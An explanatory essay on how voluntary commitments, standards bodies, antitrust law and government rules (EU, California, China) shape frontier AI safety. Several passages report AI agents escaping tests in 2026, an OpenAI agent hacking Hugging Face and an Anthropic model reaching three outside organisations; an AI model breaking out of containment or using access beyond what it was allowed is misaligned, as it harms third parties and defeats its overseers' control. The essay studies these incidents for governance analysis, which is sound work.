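In the next large agreement, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to disclose more by publishing policies for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with such a policy in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The policies typically name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them.

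| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model goes into use | 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
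| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies at Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to METR, the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI contained no conditions for stopping development. All 12 companies did describe how they would change their policies.

A published policy gives outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct, but they can still disagree about whether the company complied. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without its usual safety report, which followed weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while the company maintained that it was keeping them. Google had called the early version experimental, and the commitments did not specify which releases counted. Leaving such terms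 undefined makes an agreement hard to enforce, even when the company's conduct is public.

The latest promise is a September 2026 pact, signed by six companies, that calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

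### Permission to relax

Some companies have written into their policies what they may do if a rival is less careful. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

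Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The clause said that if a competitor passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace.

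There is a good case for such clauses. A company that keeps every safeguard while its rivals keep none may lose customers, researchers and influence without making anyone safer. A promise to keep them regardless would also be hard to believe. OpenAI's conditions would at least make a change public, so other companies would not have to guess whether one had happened.

The weakness of this argument is that every developer can make it. Suppose one reckless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, and each company that then relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each can truthfully call its own addition small, but six companies would together add three points. OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than the rival sets a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on how careful the least careful developer is.

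The clauses resemble the threat in the repeated game, where a developer stops following the standard once its rival cheats. That threat works because the cheater's payoff then falls from 10 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to relax their standards but did not commit to doing so, so a rival can't be sure of losing its advantage. If they did relax them, the public would bear much of the harm. An agreement would be safer if it punished cheaters another way, such as by cutting them off from shared research or customers.

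### A race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also improve safety, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

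In the two-developer example, adopting the standard lowers a developer's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does. If a better reputation brings in recruits and customers worth more than 2, both developers will adopt the standard without any threat of punishment. But if a developer that skips the standard while its rival adopts it gets a payoff of 20, reputation would have to be worth more than 12. The race to the top therefore works best for practices whose burden is small compared with the advantage of skipping them.

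Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. The spread of evaluators who work inside AI companies could be another example. Anthropic committed to this practice in September 2026, and OpenAI announced a similar programme soon afterwards. But OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, so the company had a strong reason to reassure people whatever Anthropic did.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom. He adds that a leading company does more to raise others' standards, but that getting ahead speeds up the whole field. This is a serious problem for his argument, because the success that lets Anthropic set an example also gives its competitors a reason to cut corners.

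### A standards authority for the frontier

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an organisation to test the most capable AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers. FINRA has real power because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

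Hassabis wanted a similar partnership for AI. The new body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed them would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these developers could voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers. It could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough.

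This plan addresses several problems that weakened earlier AI commitments. The companies would share one set of definitions, an outsider would run the tests, and the later, compulsory stage would remove the reward for cheating. But a check before release would miss harm from models still in training or used only internally, unless the body extended its rules to them.

The idea gained support quickly. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among those who endorsed it. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release.

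Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted a report that White House officials were also reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The administration drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, points to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

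The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

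| Question | Position in the September 2026 reports |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | The authority would support tests by outside organisations |
| Incidents | It would write rules for reporting safety and security failures |
| Existing promises | It would spell out how companies should carry them out |
| Auditors | It would certify them |
| Running its own tests | Undecided. CAISI (now CAISSI) already does some of this work |
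| Enforcement | Not set out |
| Membership | Undecided |

In early December 2026, the authority was still a plan. Its founders had copied FINRA's structure, but it lacked a law like the one that makes brokers obey FINRA. Without such a law, a developer that disliked a result could leave, as a member of Responsible Care could in the 1990s. The authority might still, like INPO, send expert inspectors and show each company's results to the other chief executives, but INPO's members knew that the NRC could shut them down.

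李 reports that the founders did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round, though they could include them later if their models became capable enough. If an outsider reached the same level of capability first, the authority's members would have to choose between waiting for tests and keeping up. They could then face the situation that OpenAI's relaxation clause describes.

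### Would it protect its founders?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails. His objection is about who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect.

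The founders could favour themselves in several ways without writing an unfair rule. They could choose tests their models already pass, or set the frontier threshold just below a fast-growing competitor. They could also require expensive audits, which cost a large company less per user. According to 李, some people in the industry worry most about open-weight developers, who might have to meet standards they had little part in writing.

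Hassabis's proposal offers a partial answer by exempting models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Small companies would have no new costs until they were close to competing with the leaders. Any organisation could qualify as a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

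A barrier would also help the leaders most at that point, so the exemption doesn't settle the matter. The best protection would be to let people with no stake in the founders choose the tests and the threshold, and to publish the reasons for both. The September reports do not show whether the founders' version kept Hassabis's independent board.

Other critics doubt that the industry should supervise itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked to slow it down. The leader could benefit if everyone slowed down together, since its rivals would have less chance to overtake it, though this does not make Amodei's proposal wrong. Amodei's support for legislation partly answers the criticism, because he is not asking the public to rely on voluntary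 rules alone.

### Where cooperation becomes a cartel

The conditions that let rivals keep a safety agreement also let them fix prices. The companies have to monitor one another, expect to keep dealing with one another, and be able to punish any company that breaks the agreement. Agreements among rivals are therefore suspect under competition law, and the main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans those that unreasonably restrain trade.

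American courts have long allowed companies to write technical standards together, but good intentions do not exempt them from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead engineers to do dangerous work, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. Ten years later, the court considered a vote on whether the national electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel producers had recruited 230 people to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the largest steel producer could be liable for its part in the recruiting.

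The big American carmakers' joint research programme is a closer parallel to an agreement on the pace of AI. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the companies of using it to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting this. An agreement to go slowly can delay safety work as easily as any other work, unless the companies write it carefully.

AI developers now face a similar accusation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit in which four consumers claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI down. The consumers rely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one.

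To win the suit, the consumers need evidence of an agreement, because American law usually allows rivals to act alike if each decides for itself. Four chief executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything. The case could still discourage cooperation, because a company that loses a private antitrust suit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

Opinions differ on whether developers need new antitrust protection. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid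 Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests, arguing that companies already have several ways to work together, with different degrees of protection and government oversight.

Under an established procedure, developers can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan on antitrust grounds, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. A separate law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay if it notifies the government of its work, but this law doesn't protect the companies that take part.

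Developers probably face little antitrust risk from sharing test methods or accident reports, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. A joint decision to delay new models is much riskier, because customers would get better products later. Unfortunately, the prisoner's dilemma also makes delay the hardest step for a company to take alone. Government supervision could reduce the legal risk as well as help with enforcement. Courts have given FINRA's predecessors and the stock exchanges some protection from antitrust claims where the SEC supervised their rules. A Standards Authority without a government supervisor could not count on the same treatment, so it may have lost legal protection as well as power when the executive order stalled.

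### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies can reduce their legal risk by agreeing only on general aims. The Dumfries House Principles on AI began with a meeting of AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation arranged the confidential discussions that followed. Participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the principles, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). King Charles hosted a reception for the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026.

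The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for caution in developing the most advanced AI, and for a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that they also call for people to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

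The participants are a broader group than the Standards Authority's and include Nvidia, whose chief executive had publicly opposed new AI controls. But the agreement sets no test result, deadline or definition that a rival could use to hold a company to it. A company could release a model after one day of testing or after 60 and call either prudent. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers now had to put them into practice. In his view, that includes deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and testing systems as they change.

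## Standards required by government, and the ways around them

A government can change the incentives that undermine voluntary agreements by fining a developer that doesn't follow a standard, keeping its product off the market or refusing to buy from it. But companies, and even government agencies, have found ways around compulsory standards, and a badly timed mandate can hold a technology back.

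### Two American purchasing rules

In the late 1950s, a customer that changed to another maker's computer usually had to rewrite its programs. The US Defense Department, one of the largest buyers of computers, brought manufacturers and users together in May 1959 to plan a common language for business programs. They finished the first version of the language, COBOL, within about a year. In 1960, the department announced that it would not buy or lease a computer without a COBOL compiler unless the maker could show that a compiler would bring no benefit. That December, RCA and Remington Rand ran almost identical COBOL programs on two very different machines. IBM and Honeywell had been developing their own languages, but they supplied COBOL too, and it became the most common language for business programs.

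Thirty years later, the government tried something similar with networks. From August 1990, a rule called GOSIP required federal agencies to ask for the OSI protocols when they bought new network equipment. Many agencies bought products that could use OSI and then ran TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, on them. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

| | COBOL, 1960 | OSI under GOSIP, 1990 |
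|---|---|---|
| Main alternative | Several makers' languages, none of them common to all | TCP/IP, which already worked on many makers' machines |
| Working products | Within a year | Few and often expensive |
| What one buyer gained alone | Programs that could move to another computer | Little, until the people it wanted to reach switched too |
| Government's weight | A leading customer in a small market | A large customer in a much bigger market |

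Both rules applied to what government offices bought and didn't require them to use it. Military offices had a reason to use the compilers they bought, because they could keep their COBOL programs when they changed computers. An agency that used only OSI would have cut itself off from everyone on TCP/IP, which made OSI less attractive as the internet grew. While the mandate was in force, the internet doubled in size about every 13 months, from about 300,000 computers in October 1990 to nearly 5 million in January 1995.

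Two cases aren't enough to show which difference mattered most, but a third helps. TCP/IP itself got its start through a mandate. The Defense Department told everyone on its research network, the ARPANET, to switch to TCP/IP by January 1983, and then turned off the older protocol. The network had only a few hundred computers and the department controlled it, so the department could force people to use TCP/IP as well as buy products that supported it. By 1990, no agency had that kind of control over the internet.

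A purchasing rule for AI could fail the way GOSIP did. Agencies might buy a certified model to satisfy the rule, then do their work on a better, uncertified one.

### One phone standard or several

In 1987, operators from 13 European countries agreed to build their digital mobile networks to a common standard, GSM, and European law reserved radio frequencies for it. The US Federal Communications Commission let each carrier choose its own technology. Most American carriers chose GSM, TDMA (an American system) or CDMA (developed by the California company Qualcomm). CDMA carries many calls on the same frequencies at once, and each phone uses a code to pick out its own.

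Europeans took up mobile phones faster than Americans. At the end of 2000, the United States had about 39 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Germany had nearly 60 and Britain more than 70. Europe's common standard made roaming easier and phones cheaper, but the markets also differed in other ways. For example, Americans, unlike most Europeans, usually paid to receive mobile calls.

Neil Gandal, David Salant and Leonard Waverman compared the two policies in *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks* (2003). They pointed out that people on incompatible networks can still phone each other, so the network effect is weaker than it first appears. They also saw the rise of CDMA as a benefit of the American approach. Europe later chose a form of CDMA for its own third-generation networks, so it gained from a technology that its policy had shut out of the second generation. But CDMA's rise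 was also partly due to government, because South Korea made it the national standard in the 1990s, which gave Qualcomm an important early customer.

*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2014) explains why a single standard can slow improvement. Suppose an improvement costs 30, and two firms that share a standard would each gain 20 from it, whoever paid. Neither firm will pay, although together they would gain 40. With separate standards, the firm that makes the improvement can also take customers from the other, and it will pay if that raises its gain to 40. Cabral and Salant conclude that two standards can be worth keeping while a technology is still developing, even though customers lose the advantages of compatibility.

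A single compulsory test for AI could similarly weaken the incentive to invent better tests. But if developers can choose between safety tests, they may prefer the easiest one. Competition between phone systems did not have this drawback, because customers could judge the quality of their calls.

### Rules and standards in uncertain markets

In *The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets* (2017), Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo looked for a more general pattern, using the German part of a European survey of companies' innovation. They measured innovation efficiency, or how much companies spend to achieve their innovation.

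| | Predictable market | Uncertain market |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

They explain the pattern by what regulators and companies know, and by who controls the rules. When a market is changing unpredictably, regulators know much less than companies, so their rules fit badly, while a committee can draw on its members' knowledge. In a settled market, regulators know enough to write sensible rules, while established companies can turn a committee's standard against newcomers.

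AI is plainly an uncertain market, so the study's findings support standards over regulation for now. But the findings are correlations from a survey of German businesses, few of which made anything as dangerous as a frontier model might be. The study also did not measure safety, and a rule that made innovation less efficient could still be worth having if it prevented a disaster. Europe, California and China have each combined legal duties with standards, but they differ in who writes the standards.

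### Europe's code of practice

The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. All providers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks.

No harmonised standard existed for these duties, so 13 independent experts wrote a code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that they could expect less scrutiny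 and smaller fines.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The list includes none of the big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it has to show its compliance in another way.

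The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

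The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests show that the office now expects providers to have either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters by other means.

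The first hard case concerns AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, though officially it was still assessing their replies.

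Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not prevent the incidents. The incidents do not prove that either company broke the code, and the Commission has not yet published a finding on whether they did. Most leading Western developers have signed so far, which meets the sign-up test, but there is little public evidence about the other two tests.

### California's use of companies' own rules

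California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets developers choose the precautions because they have most of the expertise, and lets the state check their claims. This also produces evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar duties, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

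A framework written by the company is more likely to keep up with the technology than one written by a committee. SB 53 requires the company to update its framework at least once a year and to cover models that only employees use, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But the law holds developers to their own commitments, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, an objection raised in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

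The first public accusation under SB 53 was about what one of those commitments meant. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring extra protection against misbehaviour by any such model. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Midas's founder argued that a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

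Even a proven breach would not cost a large developer much. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Damage to the developer's reputation might matter more than the fine.

Nobody can yet say how well companies comply overall. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the state's first annual reports aren't due until January 2027, and they will combine and anonymise the information. Companies send their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's emergency office, so the public can't compare those assessments with the companies' conduct.

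California may soon write some of the standards itself. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a report recommending that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies. The report also recommends independent testing during training, development and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations would need new legislation.

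### China's numerical thresholds

China gives companies less choice. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. In February 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published TC260-003, which set out what the assessment should cover. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register has a strong reason to follow it.

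The 2024 document contained the kind of precise thresholds that most Western AI rules lack.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
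| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last two rows work well together because a model that refuses everything could pass the first of the two but would fail the second.

A provider can game the thresholds more easily if it can repeat the test. Suppose a model refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse. In a random sample of 300, it has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% by luck. With ten fresh samples, it has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. Providers can also assess their own models and write the questions themselves, although the authorities run their own tests before registration.

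The document lists 31 kinds of risk. Many concern political content, discrimination or violations of other people's rights, and the tests mostly check the content of a model's answers. They are much less useful for finding out whether it could break into a network. A registered model has therefore met a definite standard, but that standard may not cover the dangers that most worry frontier developers.

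China also has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, which took effect in September 2025. The height of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. Files must also carry hidden information about where the content came from. Anyone can measure a visible label, but people can crop it out, and many programs strip hidden information from files.

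Evidence on compliance comes mainly from the authorities. In June 2025, the internet regulator said that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. This shows that the regulator acts against offenders, but outsiders can't tell what share of products comply because they don't know how many it examined.

### Choosing a friendlier judge

When a standard has real consequences, companies have more reason to move outside its scope. They can do this partly by choosing who applies it. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied how the owner of a technology picks an organisation to endorse it. A strict organisation is more likely to reject the technology or demand concessions, but its approval persuades more users.

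Suppose a product's hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers will adopt it only if they expect at least 70. If a body approves everything, its approval leaves them expecting 50. Approval from a body that accepts only products above 40 raises their expectation to 70. An unknown developer will choose the second body, because it is the most lenient one that convinces customers. If a famous developer's name adds 20 to what customers expect, that developer can go to the first body and still reach 70. Lerner and Tirole found that the owner of a more attractive technology can choose a friendlier body and make fewer concessions, so a dominant vendor may face the least demanding check.

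Customers in this model care about the quality that the organisation checks. If they don't care whether an AI system could harm strangers, even an unknown developer has no commercial reason to choose a strict assessor. The September 2026 pact between the White House and AI companies appeared to leave the choice of evaluator to the companies. California has tried to limit the risk of lenient assessment with two laws passed in 2026. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

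Companies can also try to change which government regulates them. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on the state laws and then override them where the two cover the same risks. OpenAI argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access to information. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal tests were ready, leaving neither system working.

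OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, however, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That is hard to explain if the company was simply seeking the weakest regulator. A company may prefer one strict national rule to many different state rules, or prefer strict state rules to having no rules while Congress does nothing.

### Keeping a model inside the company

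The summer's escapes happened during tests, so a rule that applies only at release would miss them. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted by Constantin doubt that it covers testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The investigations may settle which reading is right.

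California's SB 53 applies to internal use, but OpenAI's breakout fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, as The Next Web reported. The law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and hacking a website normally causes neither. The public knew about the breakout because OpenAI disclosed it.

The exception for internal use probably becomes more important as capabilities grow. A company can use a powerful model to write software, run experiments and help build the next model, so it can profit from the model without releasing it. A rule that applies only to released models might then encourage developers to keep their most dangerous models where outsiders can't see them. But a rule that also covers internal use could hinder safety research, since researchers may need to run a risky model to learn how to control it.

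### Staying below a threshold

Most AI laws exempt small developers by applying only above a certain size. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework.

Computing power is easy to count, but developers need less of it each year to reach the same ability. If the amount falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations will need only 10²⁵ after about two years. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with leading models of the time, though its published size and training data imply about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but only after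 someone notices that it is.

Thresholds based on ability solve this problem, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, both sides accepted that the model had reached OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI said its extra safeguards applied only if the model also had a second ability. A company that writes its own thresholds can add conditions like this before a difficult release. A regulator could require it to publish any change in advance.

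### Open-weight models from abroad

A developer in another country may never deal with a regulator. If it publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. China's registration rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't close this gap for other countries.

The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market. If a developer refuses to supply Europe and a European business builds the model into a product anyway, that business counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. It has to meet the rules for a model it did not train and may know little about. This gives regulators someone to fine, but it doesn't stop a private user or a criminal from running the same weights.

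Few governments are ready for this. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries' public arrangements for frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in the area that includes data, supply chains and open-source AI. The contributors included staff of Alibaba, Baidu and other companies with an interest in the rules for open models. The assessment relied on published information, so it may have missed some of what governments do.

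The danger grows as open-weight models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that these models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, which suggests that a mandate covering only the leading developers would delay access to a dangerous ability by months. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or otherwise prepare.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

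In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would cover more than the release of models. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. With the White House's own order stalled, the plan would depend on Congress.

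OpenAI's June proposal requires a government evaluation before release but, as Khan points out, gives the evaluator no power to block the model. A developer could also go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. If CAISI (now CAISSI) had too few staff, a queue like the one for cryptographic certificates would therefore let developers release models untested.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
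|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Compulsory before release | Compulsory, with evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block | None for the evaluator | Government can block risky training |
| Use of a new model to build the next | CAISI would develop ways to measure it | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors.

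Parts of the plan could have that effect. Testing and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue, and Anthropic's staff know more about the newest models than most officials do. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier. Khan also warns that a body free to update its own standards is open to constant influence from the most technically capable companies. Public consultation and published reasons for each change would limit that influence but slow the updates.

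The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply to whichever company had just trained the strongest model, and would use up 90 days of that company's four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models. The leader might lose less ground to American rivals, since they would face the same wait after a similar advance. Much would depend on who decides what counts as a "much stronger" model. Sacks's objection would be a good one if the leading companies could decide, whereas giving the decision to an independent regulator would make the plan more like the outside enforcement that the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma need.

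### OpenAI's call for international standards

A national law leaves out foreign developers, which is one reason OpenAI wants standards that many countries share. In July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

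OpenAI published a more detailed proposal on 21 September, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes. The work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, and build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries. OpenAI suggested three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards AI that develops its own successors, and how much research inside a company AI already does;
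- which automated research should prompt immediate review by a person;
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

Agreeing on these standards would be useful. A shared scale for incidents would let governments compare escapes in different countries, and the first two subjects deal with internal use, which many laws cover poorly. But OpenAI said explicitly that the standards would not be licences or compulsory reviews before release. Each government would decide whether to make them law.

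A country could therefore attract developers by leaving the standards out of its law or enforcing them lightly. Altman's forum would partly address this, because a country that ignored the rules could lose access to American models. That threat is strong against a country with no good alternative to those models, but much weaker against China, which has capable models of its own and was not among the ten countries OpenAI listed.

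OpenAI has also said that it will support common international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Even if every government accepted the same test result, each would still have to make its own developers act on it, knowing that a country that slowed development could fall behind one that did not.

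## Insurers, private buyers and courts as enforcers

Private parties can also pressure a developer to follow a standard if they control something the developer needs. An insurer can refuse cover, a customer can buy elsewhere, and a card network can stop processing payments. A court can order a company to pay damages for harm that following the standard would have prevented.

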